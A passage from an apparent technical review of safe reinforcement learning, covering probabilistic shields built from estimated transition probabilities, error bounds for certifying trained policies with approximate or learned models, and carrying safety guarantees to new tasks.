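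A shield that used the observed frequency would set *b*'s risk to 0 after ten samples without a failure and allow *a* with probability 0.1. If *b*'s true failure rate is one in twenty, ten samples contain no failures about 60% of the time, and a policy under the resulting shield can have a violation probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145.

### Where reward is lost

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also bound how much reward the shield can lose compared with the best safe policy, under the conditional determinism described earlier. As with known probabilities, part of the loss comes from the error in β. Another part comes from the gap between the learned set and the true probabilities, measured by η, the largest total variation distance between a learned next-state distribution and the true one. With discounted rewards, the loss has a third part, because their proof uses the best safe policy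 for only T steps and then switches to a policy that is safe for every member of the set.

A large T makes the switch cheaper but gives the model errors more steps to build up. If β is exact and the learned and true models have the same minimum risks, the loss, as a share of the range between the lowest and highest possible returns, is at most

γ^T + Tη / (κ + Tη),

where γ is the discount factor and κ is how far the safest policy stays below the violation limit in the worst case. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the best choice of T is about 250, and the bound still permits a loss of 80% of the range. An η of 0.001 would itself take millions of samples for a transition with a probability near one half. The theorem therefore shows that the loss disappears in the limit, but it says little about the loss at realistic sample sizes.

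### Transitions that never appear in the data

The upper end of the interval stays above zero for every transition that never occurs, however many samples there are. So without further knowledge, the worst case includes a small chance of jumping from any state straight to a disaster.

One solution is to use a known transition graph, which lists the states that can follow each action. An engineer can often provide this from the machine's design, knowing, for example, that a motor can't go from cold to burning in one step. Then only the probabilities have to be estimated from data.

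The other solution uses a known minimum probability, p_min, for every transition that can happen. If the lower ends of the intervals for all the observed next states add up to more than 1 − p_min, no transition can be missing, because a missing one would have a probability of at least p_min.

For a model with 50 states and four actions, the learner must allow for 50 × 4 × 50 = 10,000 possible transitions. If an action always leads to the same next state, ruling out any other next state takes about 1,300 samples when p_min is 0.01 and 12,900 when p_min is 0.001. Actions with several possible next states need more samples.

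Engineers can't confirm p_min from the data. Suppose they set it to 0.001, but an action causes a failure with probability 0.0001. There is more than a 25% chance that the failure won't appear in 12,900 samples of that action. The shield then treats the failure as impossible, although using the action 100 times carries a risk of about 1%.

### Testing the robust shields

The experiments use three simulated environments in two variants each.

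| Environment | Safety rule | Required probability | States used by the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast download at most 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, random danger | Keep a danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 | 2,222 |
| Grid with bombs | Never step on a bomb | 0.5 | 225 |
| Grid with bombs and medics | After a bomb, reach a medic within ten steps and stay for one more | 0.99 | 4,950 |
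| PAC-MAN | Never meet the ghost | 0.95 | 4,624 |
| Slippery PAC-MAN | Never meet the ghost, though moves go wrong 10% of the time | 0.5 | 4,624 |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. They compared four shields: one given the exact probabilities, one using point estimates, a robust shield given the graph, and a robust shield given only p_min. They trained the policies with PPO under each shield.

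Both robust shields met the required probability wherever the researchers could build them. In slippery PAC-MAN, the smallest samples gave intervals too wide to build a robust shield. The robust shields earned low rewards with few samples, but their rewards approached the exact shield's as the number of samples increased. The shield built from point estimates often earned high rewards, notably in PAC-MAN, but frequently fell below the required probability at small and moderate sample sizes.

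The comparison supports the argument for intervals, but it is weak evidence that the robust shields meet their exact limits. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and the results average three training runs. If all 15 episodes are safe, the violation probability could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. Pooling 45 safe episodes from three runs lowers this bound to 6.4%. The task with medics allows a violation probability of only 1%, and showing that a policy meets this limit at the same confidence takes 299 episodes without a violation. The published averages cover several evaluations during training, which adds episodes, but the policy changes between evaluations.

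Fifteen episodes are more informative when the required probability is 0.5, since a policy that only just meets it would have 12 or more safe episodes less than 2% of the time. A small evaluation can also reveal a large failure, as probably happened with the point estimates. But three runs are too few to test the 95% confidence level. Even if each run used fresh data and one dataset in twenty gave an unsafe shield, all three shields would be safe 86% of the time.

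The first media-streaming task is also a weak test of estimation. Its safety counter goes up by exactly one each time the policy chooses the fast download, so a single sample is enough for point estimates to get the safety-relevant transitions right.

The rewards may be lower than the method can achieve, because the implementation keeps the policy's choices simple by raising every next state's minimum budget by the same amount. The policy therefore can't save its budget for the states where taking risks would increase reward the most.

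The approach also needs a simulator that can start from any state. PAC-MAN has four actions per state, so sampling each action 20,000 times in every state takes about 370 million simulated steps. On a real machine, someone would have to try the dangerous actions thousands of times before the shield existed. A certificate based on simulated samples covers the real machine only if the simulator's probabilities are right.

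### Collecting the data during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that estimates the transition probabilities from its own training data, without a separate sampling stage. The learner is given the transition graph and starts every episode from the same state. By default, it rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes.

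The shield allows an action if some way of continuing stays safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95, assuming the worst-case values in the learned intervals. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose safety probability is within 0.01 of the highest. As with the shields of Jansen and colleagues, this rule doesn't bound the probability of a violation over a whole episode, because a policy can take the permitted risk repeatedly.

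A cautious shield can also prevent the learner from collecting the data needed to relax it. An untried action has a wide interval, so the shield blocks it and the interval stays wide. Brorholt and colleagues therefore choose a random action 5% of the time, whether or not the shield allows it, which leaves about five actions unprotected in a 100-step episode. Restricting the random choices to allowed actions kept the learner from finding better routes in two of the five test environments.

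The default intervals start wide, move towards the observed frequencies, and converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data, but they have no stated confidence level at any finite sample size. When tested, intervals with a stated confidence level needed more data and sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

Each configuration ran 100 times, and a model checker, a program that calculates probabilities from the model, computed the exact violation probability of each final policy. The adaptive shields generally caused about as many violations during training as a shield with the true probabilities. In a simulated aircraft task, however, the final policies had a violation probability of 8.3%. The learner had found an imperfect route early and used it often, which narrowed the intervals along it. Routes it had rarely tried had a higher estimated worst-case risk, so the shield kept the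 learner on the familiar route.

The results also depended heavily on how far ahead the shield looked. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries a risk at every step. The violation probability was 40.1% when the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, and zero when it looked 100 steps ahead. In another task, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well. Extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut violations from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

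Some earlier methods didn't need the graph. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, learn an automaton, a machine with finitely many states, from the sequences of actions and observations in training. Their algorithm merges two histories into one state if the behaviour that follows them in the data matches for long enough. The shield can then block an action the agent has never tried in its current situation because that action went badly in a similar one.

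The shield treats an action as safe when the automaton has no record of what follows it. This lets the agent keep exploring, but the shield guarantees safety only once the automaton reproduces everything the real system can do. The method also assumes that the agent's action and the environment's response together determine the outcome. Over 30 runs of a car-racing task, the shield reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour by about 77%. In a grid with another robot, the number fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the final policies were safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without a shield.

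Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, likewise assume that unvisited states are safe. They build an abstract model from observed frequencies, find small parts of it in which violations are too likely, and train the agent offline on those parts. Violations during exploration fell by an average of 40.3% compared with standard algorithms. A method that assumes unvisited states are safe can reduce harm, but it can't certify a limit on violations before the agent has encountered the dangerous states.

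### Continuous states

Interval methods count visits to each state, which doesn't work if the state is a position or a speed that never repeats exactly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts how the state will change and gives an uncertainty that is larger for states farther from the data.

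The method starts with a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves under that controller. When the policy proposes an action, the shield predicts what would happen if the backup controller took over on the next step. For each later step, it computes an ellipsoid that should contain the state with high probability. If all the ellipsoids are within the safe region and the last is inside the invariant set, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

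If each check has a 0.0001 probability of failing, the probability that any fails in 1,000 steps is at most 0.1, so the episode is safe with probability at least 0.9. This guarantee requires the backup controller to keep the system in the invariant set under every possible disturbance. The system must also respond smoothly, the Gaussian process must have well-calibrated uncertainty, and the predicted states must follow a nearly Gaussian distribution. A robot's foot hitting the ground can make the smoothness and near-Gaussian assumptions less accurate.

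At the end of training, the shielded policies had a measured safety probability of 1 in all ten tasks, averaged over five runs. Some violations occurred early in training because the Gaussian process was still poorly calibrated. In a task with a hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action. The robot earned 1,000, the full bonus for staying upright, but this result shows that the supplied controller is safe and is little evidence about safe learning.

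### Replacing the model with a risk estimate

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the safety model with a neural network trained to estimate the lowest expected future cost after each action. The policy has a budget of expected cost. If its proposed action probabilities would exceed that budget, the shield shifts probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost until the average estimated cost is within the budget.

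The guarantee depends on Δ, the network's largest error over all states and actions. When the starting budget is large enough for the estimated minimum cost, the expected discounted cost is at most

budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor for cost. With γ = 0.99, the extra term is 200Δ. An error of 0.05 in a single state could therefore add 10 to the bound, as much as the entire cost limit in four of the six test tasks. Nobody can measure Δ for a neural network in a large environment, because the worst error may be in a state that the agent has never visited. An interval from counted samples has a stated confidence, whereas ProSh gives a certificate only if someone can bound this error separately. Its reward guarantee is also limited to deterministic environments.

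Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. ProSh's average cost stayed below the limit throughout training in two speed-limit tasks, and after a short initial period in two tasks that involve driving in circles. In the two tasks with a goal and hazards, the average was mostly below the limit, but in one of them the spread between runs extended above it. The only consistently safer method earned almost no reward in those two tasks. These results are encouraging for problems with too many states to list in a table, but they concern average costs and don't establish the size of Δ.

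### Signs that an assumption is false

A certificate based on estimates should come with a plan for checking them while the policy runs. The operator can keep counting transitions and compute new intervals from the new data. If the environment hasn't changed and the model is right, the old and new intervals both contain the true value with high confidence, so they should overlap.

The action with 1,000 clean samples has an upper bound of 0.0099. If 30 of its next 1,000 uses end in failure, the new interval at the same τ starts at about 0.013. The intervals don't overlap, so something is wrong. The machine may have worn out, the simulator may have been inaccurate, or the safety model may lack a feature such as the filter. A new frequency slightly outside the old interval is weaker evidence, because the new data also contain sampling error.

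Observing a transition that the graph excludes is much clearer evidence, since a single occurrence proves the graph wrong. If the graph came from data and p_min, either p_min was too high or the original samples missed the transition by chance. Either way, the operator has to suspend the certificate and rebuild the shield with the new transition. This evidence can come late. A transition with probability 0.0001 takes 10,000 attempts on average to appear, and its first appearance may be the accident the shield was meant to prevent.

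If β at the start exceeds the limit, the engineers can't build a shield. They may just need more data, as with the ten samples in the running example. To check, they can repeat the calculation with the most favourable probabilities in the intervals. If the lowest achievable risk is then within the limit, more samples may help. If it is still above the limit, no policy that uses only the retained features can meet the limit, provided the intervals contain the true values, so the engineers must change the machine, the model or the limit.

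The other methods have similar warning signs. In the aircraft task, the adaptive shield usually had no action that met its threshold, so it fell back on the least risky ones. The hopping robot's backup controller never handed control to the policy. With ProSh, an operator can compare predicted and observed costs, but only in states that the agent visits.

All these checks need data from the environment where the policy will act. If a real fan can stop but the simulator never lets it, more simulated steps will still agree with the intervals, and only data from a real motor can reveal the error.

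## Certifying an already trained policy with an approximate model

Teams often train a policy first and think about certifying it afterwards. They have a neural network that performs well and a smaller, approximate model of the environment, either written by hand as equations or learned from data. They can calculate the policy's risk in that model, but then they have to add an allowance for the difference between the model and the environment.

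### How model errors add up over an episode

A common measure of this difference is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. If the motor overheats in the next step with probability 0.020 in the model and 0.021 in reality, and otherwise stays normal, the distance is 0.001.

Suppose the distance is at most η for every state and action, the model labels every bad state correctly, and the policy chooses its actions based only on the model's state. Then the probability of a violation within H steps differs by at most Hη between the model and the concrete environment.

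This follows from comparing runs of the two that start in matching states. Distributions at distance η share at least 1 − η of their probability, so the random draws can be paired so that the next states match with probability at least 1 − η. While the states match, the policy acts the same way in both runs. The runs therefore separate with probability at most η at each step, and at most Hη within H steps. A violation can happen in one run and not the other only after they separate, so the two violation probabilities differ by at most Hη.

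With η = 0.001 and H = 100, the allowance is 10 percentage points, so a computed risk of 2% certifies only that the real risk is at most 12%. The real risk can come close to that bound. If the failure probability per step is 0.0002 in the model and 0.0012 in reality, the risk over 100 steps is 2% in the model and 11.3% in reality. To certify a bound of 3%, the engineers would need an η of 0.0001.

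Expected cost is more sensitive to model error. If each step costs between 0 and C, two runs that have separated can differ by C in every remaining step. They have separated before step t with probability at most (t − 1)η, so their expected costs differ by at most

ηC × (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = ηC × H(H − 1)/2.

For the same η and H, with C = 1, the allowance is 4.95, so a computed cost of 2 certifies only that the true cost is at most 6.95. Doubling the episode length roughly quadruples the allowance. If the model's costs are also wrong by up to ε per step, the engineers have to add Hε to the allowance.

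The running example has two steps, so the allowance is η. Suppose the first step leads with probability 0.01 to a state s2 where both actions cost 1, but the model gives s2 a probability of 0. A policy that takes *a* with probability 0.1 in s1 then has a true expected cost of 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.109, just under the bound of 0.11. Lowering the model's limit to 0.09 solves the problem, because the true cost is then at most 0.0991.

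### Errors in every state and errors on average

These bounds require the largest error over all states and actions, which sampling a continuous environment cannot measure, though it can give an average. Let L be the average error over all the steps of complete H-step episodes under one policy. The side-by-side argument still works, because the runs separate at each step with probability at most the average error at that step, and these averages add up to HL. The allowance for the violation probability is therefore HL, but only for that policy and its usual starting states.

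Suppose the robot arm's model has an error of 0.1 when the motor is hot and no error otherwise, and the policy keeps the motor hot in 1% of steps. The average error L is then 0.001, and the allowance over 100 steps is 0.1. If the team retrains the policy and the motor is now hot in half the steps, L rises to 0.05 and the allowance to 5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The average is also misleading if an operator starts the original policy with a hot motor, because the error in the first step alone can use up the allowance for the whole episode.

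The model's average error can look very low when measured on a cautious policy, because the policy rarely visits the states that the model describes badly. Those states may well be the dangerous ones, since a good policy avoids danger.

### States that behave almost alike

Bounding the error is easier with a measure of how differently two merged states behave. Bisimulation provides the exact test for merging states. For safety properties, the test can compare labels such as "overheated" instead of rewards. Two states that pass are called bisimilar, and any property defined by the labels, such as "the motor never overheats", has the same probability from both.

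Exact bisimulation is fragile, because it separates a state with a failure probability of 0.020 from one with 0.021. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, use a distance instead. For a fixed policy, the distance between two states is 1 if their labels differ. Otherwise it is

d(s₁, s₂) = γ × W(P(s₁), P(s₂)),

where γ is a discount factor and P(s) is the distribution of the next state from s under the policy. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Here d itself measures how far, so d appears on both sides of the equation.

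For example, suppose one state leads to a failed state with probability 0.02 and another with probability 0.03, and both otherwise lead to the same safe state. Turning one distribution into the other means moving 0.01 of probability between the safe state and the failed state, which are 1 apart because their labels differ. With γ = 0.99, the distance between the two original states is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Bisimilar states have distance 0.

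Calculating d for every pair of states is intractable in a continuous environment. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, averaged over the states the policy visits in the long run, the distance between a concrete state and its state in the model is at most

γL / (1 − γ),

where L is now the average error over those visits. The same expression bounds the average error in the discounted probability of reaching a labelled state. It is the discounted counterpart of HL, with γ/(1 − γ) = 99 in place of H when γ is 0.99.

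Another bound limits the distance between two individual states that share a model state, but it includes an extra factor, the sum of the reciprocals of the two states' visiting frequencies. If the policy spends one step in 10,000 in each state, the factor is 20,000, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for rarely visited states.

### Learning the model and a simpler policy together

AlwaysSafe and the shields start from a safety model that someone supplies. Delgrange and colleagues learn one from the behaviour of a trained policy, in six steps:

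1. Run the trained policy and record its states, actions and rewards.
2. Train an encoder, a neural network that turns each state into a short string of bits. Nine bits give 512 model states. Some bits simply copy the labels, so a bad state can never share a code with a safe one.
3. Train further networks for the model's transition probabilities and rewards, and a decoder that reconstructs the original states and actions from the codes.
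4. Train a second policy that imitates the first but chooses its actions from the codes alone. This is called distillation.
5. Run the distilled policy in the environment to estimate L.
6. Compute the distilled policy's risk in the finite model with a model checker.

The fifth step is to look up the probability that the model gave to each next state that occurred, subtract it from 1, and average the results. With confidence 1 − δ, this average is within ε of its expected value after ln(4/δ) / (2ε²) time steps. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, that is about 21,900 time steps.

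The average is an upper bound on L, but it can be loose. If a state leads to each of two others with probability one half, a perfect model has no error in that state, but the average is still 0.5. The average equals L only when the environment is deterministic.

The bound on the risk also multiplies any sampling error by 99 when γ is 0.99. Estimating the allowance, rather than the average itself, to within 0.01 therefore takes about 215 million steps. The 299 episodes without a violation that establish a violation probability below 1% take 29,900 steps at 100 steps each. For a single property, running the distilled policy directly takes far fewer steps. The learned model is more useful when the engineers want to check many properties, because the same L covers all the properties they can express with the labels.

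The 2021 method fits the model by maximising a lower bound on the likelihood of the recorded behaviour, which reduces L only indirectly. The encoder can also collapse, giving nearly every state the same code. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, an encoder trained on uniformly sampled data used only two codes. Delgrange and colleagues prevented this by training more often on transitions with rare codes.

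*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) puts the transition error directly into the training objective. A second term keeps the distilled policy's long-run behaviour in the model close to the original policy's behaviour in the environment. The new method avoided collapse and distilled policies up to ten times faster than the earlier one.

It also fixes a flaw in the older transition model, which predicted each bit of the next code independently. In the paper's example, the first bit means "goal", the second means "unsafe", and the third separates two unsafe states. The environment moves to the goal with probability 1/2 and to each unsafe state with probability 1/4. A model with independent bits gets the probability of each bit right but gives a combined probability of 1/4 to codes that are both "goal" and "unsafe", which never occur. The newer model lets the probability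 of each bit depend on the bits before it.

### Small computed risks with large error bounds

The 2023 experiments used five standard control tasks. Delgrange and colleagues trained the original policies with common reinforcement-learning algorithms, distilled them, and calculated the discounted probability of failure in each learned model with γ = 0.99. The last column of the table shows the allowance, which is their bound on L multiplied by 99.

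| Task | Failure | States in the model | Computed failure value | Bound on L | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Unsafe position or angle | 512 | 0.032 | 0.400 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | Goal not reached | 1,024 | 0 | 0.382 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | Goal not reached | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.649 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | Unsafe position or angle | 16,384 | 0.070 | 0.131 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | Safe region not reached and kept | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.540 | 53.4 |

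Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so an allowance of 13 or more can't certify a policy. An allowance of 0.05 would require an L of about 0.0005, and even the best model in the table has a bound about 260 times as large. These experiments therefore don't establish a limit on the risk in any of the five environments, although the losses are useful for comparing learned models and the computed failure values may well be close to the truth.

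The failure values are also discounted, so they are smaller than the actual probabilities of failure. If all of CartPole's failures happened at step 100, a value of 0.032 would mean that nearly 9% of episodes fail.

### Which policy the certificate covers

Any guarantee from this method covers only the distilled policy. The original network may choose different actions in two states with the same code, so the finite model alone doesn't determine its behaviour. A team that relies on the guarantee therefore has to deploy the distilled policy rather than the original network.

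Distilling a policy may reduce its performance only slightly, if at all. Delgrange and colleagues report that their distilled policies matched the original performance and sometimes exceeded it. They suggest that distillation removes some erratic behaviour because the distilled policy treats similar states alike.

A team that still wants to deploy the original policy could try to bound how often it disagrees with the distilled one. If the two policies choose different actions with probability at most ρ at each step, the side-by-side argument gives an allowance of H(η + ρ). Disagreeing once in a thousand steps would add 10 percentage points to the allowance over 100 steps. With continuous actions, the argument usually fails because two policies rarely output exactly the same number. In LunarLander, for example, the original policy chooses two numbers between −1 and 1, while the distilled policy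 chooses from three learned actions.

### Analysing the network directly

Another approach leaves the policy unchanged and analyses the network's calculations. The engineers divide the states into groups. For each group, they work out every action the network could choose from a state in it and every group those actions could lead to. The resulting model includes all the behaviour of the real system and possibly some that never happens. If no path in the model reaches an unsafe group, the original policy is safe. If a path does, it may be a false alarm, so the engineers split some groups and try again.

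In interval abstraction, each group is a box that gives every feature a lower and an upper limit, and engineers pass these limits through the network layer by layer. For example, a tiny network might have two units and an input x between 0 and 2. One unit outputs x, the other outputs the larger of x − 1 and 0, and the network subtracts the second output from the first. The robot brakes whenever the result is at least 0.

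The first unit's output is between 0 and 2 and the second's is between 0 and 1, so the calculation puts the result between −1 and 2 and can't rule out that the robot fails to brake. The true result is always between 0 and 1, because both units depend on the same x. Splitting the box at x = 1 is enough to prove that the robot always brakes, because the limits become 0 and 1 in the lower half and 0 and 2 in the upper half.

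Predicate abstraction instead groups states by whether statements such as "the obstacle is within 2 metres" and "the speed is above 1 metre per second" are true. These two statements give four groups. For each pair of groups, a solver searches for a state in the first group from which the network's action leads to the second. The model leaves out the transition only if the solver proves that no such state exists. To remove a false alarm, the engineers add a statement that separates the states they had wrongly combined, such as one that compares the speed with the braking distance.

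Both methods cover every state in a group, including those the policy rarely visits, so they avoid the problem with averages. But they need the network's weights and a correct description of the environment. Delgrange and colleagues note that Bacci and Parker's 2020 method for verifying neural policies requires the network, a deterministic environment and a formal description of the probability that an action fails. Another 2020 method, by Carr, Jansen and Topcu, handles policies with memory but requires an environment with discrete states.

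The other obstacle is the number of boxes or groups. Dividing each feature into ten intervals gives 10,000 boxes for four features and 100 million for eight. Twenty yes-or-no statements can give about a million groups. Splitting only where a false alarm occurs can avoid most of this work, but neither method is practical for a policy that takes thousands of pixels as separate features, unless the grouping can leave out most of the pixels.

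### Simulating the near future in a learned model

A shield can use a learned model without analysing all of it. Before each action, the shield encodes the current observation, simulates many futures in the model, and counts how many contain a violation. If too many do, a backup policy acts instead. The computation per decision depends on the number and length of the simulations, not on the number of states, so the shield can handle camera images.

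The simulations also add sampling error. Under Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 independent simulations. If the shield makes 1,000 decisions and all the estimates together must be that accurate with 95% confidence, each decision requires about 2,100 simulations.

More simulations don't reduce the model's error, though. Looking 15 steps ahead with η = 0.001 adds 1.5 percentage points, which is tolerable. With the LunarLander row's η of 0.131, it would add 197 points, and no number of simulations would then prove anything about the environment. A learned model is also likely to be least accurate in dangerous states, because the training data contain few of them.

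Even with a perfect model, each check covers only a limited number of future steps, so small permitted risks can add up, as with the shields of Jansen and colleagues. Certifying a whole episode requires a further argument, such as a violation budget or a proof that the backup policy stays safe after the lookahead ends. Without one, this kind of shield may prevent many accidents, but it doesn't bound their probability.

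### When a finer model closes the gap

If the engineers know the equations of a continuous system, they can try to reduce the error by using smaller groups. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* shows how this works when random noise makes the next-state probabilities change smoothly with the current state. On a regular grid, if a policy is safe with probability α in the grid model, its safety probability in the continuous system is at least about

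α − N × h × V × Δ,

where N is the number of steps, V is the volume of the safe set and Δ is the greatest distance between two points in a cell. The constant h limits how quickly the probability density of the next state changes as the current state moves. Two points in a cell are at most Δ apart, so their densities differ by at most hΔ at any next state, and adding this up over the safe set gives hVΔ per step. This is Hη again, with an η that shrinks in proportion to the cells.

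The bound can require a very fine grid. In the paper's test problem, a simulated vehicle moves for 15 steps in a 10 by 10 area, which is divided into 2,500 cells, each 0.2 wide. Random disturbances to the vehicle's position have a variance of 0.025 in each direction, which makes h about 24. If the safe set fills the area, the allowance is more than 10,000, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 10¹⁴ cells.

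Much of this requirement comes from the formula, which assumes the largest possible difference in density across the whole area, although the vehicle's next position is almost certain to be in a small part of it. Calculating the total variation distance directly would reduce the requirement to about 115 million cells, still 46,000 times as many as in the experiment. The experiments test each policy in 1,000 simulated runs, which provide reasonable evidence about its safety, but that evidence doesn't come from this bound.

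Without noise, smaller cells may not reduce the total variation error at all. One example is a system that doubles its position at every step and wraps around at 1. Each cell maps onto two cells. The exact position determines which of the two comes next, but the cell doesn't, so the best model gives each a probability of one half. The error is then 0.5 in every state, however small the cells are. This effect probably explains part of the large errors in the table above, because most of those tasks are deterministic between resets.

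Total variation treats a miss by one cell as equal to a miss by the whole length of the system. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, instead use the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account the distance between positions, so landing in a neighbouring cell counts as a small error. Their models are robust MDPs in which the set for each cell and action includes the true next-state distributions. From these sets they calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability that the system completes its task safely. If the bounds are too far apart, they repeat the calculation with smaller cells.

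The gap provably shrinks to zero if the sets shrink to zero width as the cells get smaller. The bounds then meet at the best achievable probability, and the procedure reaches any chosen accuracy in finite time. The proof gives no general limit on the number of refinements this takes.

Whether the sets shrink depends on how the engineers build them. Suppose the random disturbance has four equally likely ranges. The first sends the system to cell 1 or 2, the second to 3 or 4, the third to 5 or 6, and the fourth to 7 or 8. Cells 7 and 8 are unsafe. An interval MDP records only a separate probability interval for each cell. Each interval here runs from 0 to 0.25, so the unsafe cells together could have any probability from 0 to 0.5.

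Splitting each disturbance range and each cell in half doesn't narrow the bounds. There are now eight disturbance ranges, each with probability 0.125, and 16 cells, four of them unsafe. Each cell has a probability between 0 and 0.125, so the total for the unsafe cells is still between 0 and 0.5.

A set-valued MDP assigns a probability of 0.25 to cells 7 and 8 together, without specifying how it divides between them. Both cells are unsafe, so the probability of a violation is exactly 0.25. If only cell 8 were unsafe, the probability of a violation would be between 0 and 0.25, and smaller cells would narrow that range.

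Gracia and Lahijanian prove that this set-valued construction always converges under their assumptions. They show that the interval construction can fail to converge when the system stretches distances, as in the doubling example. In their counterexample, the bounds remain 0 and 1 however small the cells are. This failure applies to one common way of calculating the intervals, not to interval MDPs in general. They note that tighter intervals do converge for some systems, such as those with simple dynamics and additive Gaussian noise.

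The constructions were compared on a heating problem in which a controller has to bring a temperature to between 20.75 and 21.25 degrees within 20 steps while keeping it between 19 and 22. After eight refinements, the set-valued model had 1,280 states and 256 disturbance ranges, and its upper and lower bounds differed by at most 2 percentage points. The interval model's bounds didn't improve with refinement. The results were similar for a cart that has to reach a charging station within 60 steps while avoiding obstacles. If the cart drives through water, it has to dry off on a carpet before going to the station.

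The heating problem has only one dimension. The same resolution in three dimensions would need about 2.1 billion states, so refinement is practical mainly for systems with few safety-relevant features, or for systems with more features that need small cells in only a few places. The theory also requires known equations, a finite set of actions, bounded disturbances, and dynamics that vary smoothly with the state and the disturbance.

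Refining the cells removes only the error from grouping states. If the next-state probabilities from the equations are wrong by 0.001 at every step, the allowance of 10 percentage points over 100 steps remains, however small the cells are.

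## Carrying the guarantee to a new task or environment

Every certificate so far applies to a single environment. But a robot arm may get new targets, move to another factory, or go from a simulator to a real workbench. Whether its certificate still holds depends on whether the change affects the safety model.

A new reward doesn't affect the guarantee, so the engineers can keep the safety model. Suppose someone swaps the rewards in the running example, so that action b earns the reward in s10 and action a earns it in s11. The best safe policy now always takes b in s10 and a in s11, which earns a reward of 1 at an expected cost of 0.1. The old policy, which takes a with probability 1/9 in s10 and never in s11, is still within the limit but earns only 0.8, so the learner needs a new policy.

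New dynamics may or may not invalidate the safety model. If only p changes, the safety model stays the same, and any policy that ignores the second digit and takes action a at most one time in ten is still within the limit. If the new environment sometimes leads to a state where both actions have a cost, the safety model is wrong and the certificate for those policies fails too.

Moving from a simulator to a physical machine usually changes the dynamics in ways nobody has written down, so engineers have to measure the difference.

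### A guide trained on costs alone

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, consider a new task with unchanged safety dynamics. They first train a guide policy in a simulator or laboratory where safety violations are acceptable, giving it the costs but no task reward. A second policy, the student, then learns the real task, where violations are not acceptable, and the guide takes over some of the student's actions.

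With no reward, a guide could meet the cost limit by standing still. Yang and colleagues therefore reward it for the distance it moves in each step. When they instead encouraged a guide only to vary its actions, it was also safe but explored a smaller area, and students needed more practice to learn from it.

The guide's environment, called the source task, leaves out everything specific to the real task, called the target task. In the experiments, the abstraction function drops the sensor readings that locate the goal and keeps the rest. According to their theorem, a policy that meets the source task's cost limit also meets the target task's limit under three conditions:

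- Both tasks have the same actions.
- The cost limit on the source task is no higher than the limit on the target task.
- The abstraction merges two states only if every action leads to the same expected future cost from both, whatever policy follows.

The third condition is weaker than the merging test in one respect, because it requires only the totals to match, not each cost and transition. As written, though, it covers every policy on the target task, including those that head for the goal. Such a policy might cross a hazard only when the goal is on the far side. Its expected cost then depends on the goal, so an abstraction that drops the goal violates the condition. But the proof needs the condition only for policies that ignore the dropped features, and any abstraction that passes the merging test satisfies this narrower version.

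### Whether the starting states have to match

Yang and colleagues call a policy safe if its expected cost, averaged over the task's usual starting states, is within the limit. Their proof of the theorem also assumes that the expected cost is within the limit from every state and after every first action. A policy can be safe on average without meeting this stronger requirement.

For example, suppose a guide for the robot arm has an expected cost of 0.02 when the motor starts cool and 0.5 when it starts hot. If one source episode in ten starts hot, the average is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068, within a limit of 0.1. If half the target episodes start hot, the average is 0.26, so the guide is no longer safe even though the actions, the limit and the safety dynamics are the same.

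The engineers can close this gap either by making sure that each group of merged states has the same starting probability in both tasks, or by showing that the guide is within the limit from every possible starting state. The paper's appendix tries to do the first by deriving the source task's starting probabilities from the target task's, but its formula takes a weighted average over each group where it should take a sum. Two equally likely starting states that share a group would together get a probability of 0.5 instead of 1.

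### Protecting the student

The theorem covers a guide that acts alone for the whole episode, but a student has to act to learn the task. Yang and colleagues tried two ways to share control. With linear decay, the guide chooses most actions at the start of training and gradually fewer as training goes on. With control switch, the student acts until the first cost occurs, and the guide then acts for the rest of the episode.

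The student also earns a bonus for actions the guide would likely take. The weight on this bonus is λ, the same multiplier that penalises cost. λ rises while the student's estimated cost is over the limit and falls once the student is safe, so the student imitates the guide mainly while its own behaviour is still unsafe.

No theorem covers the student, even under control switch. In the running example, control switch gives no protection, because a cost can occur only in the last step and the guide never acts. An untrained student that takes action *a* half the time has an expected cost of 0.5, five times the limit.

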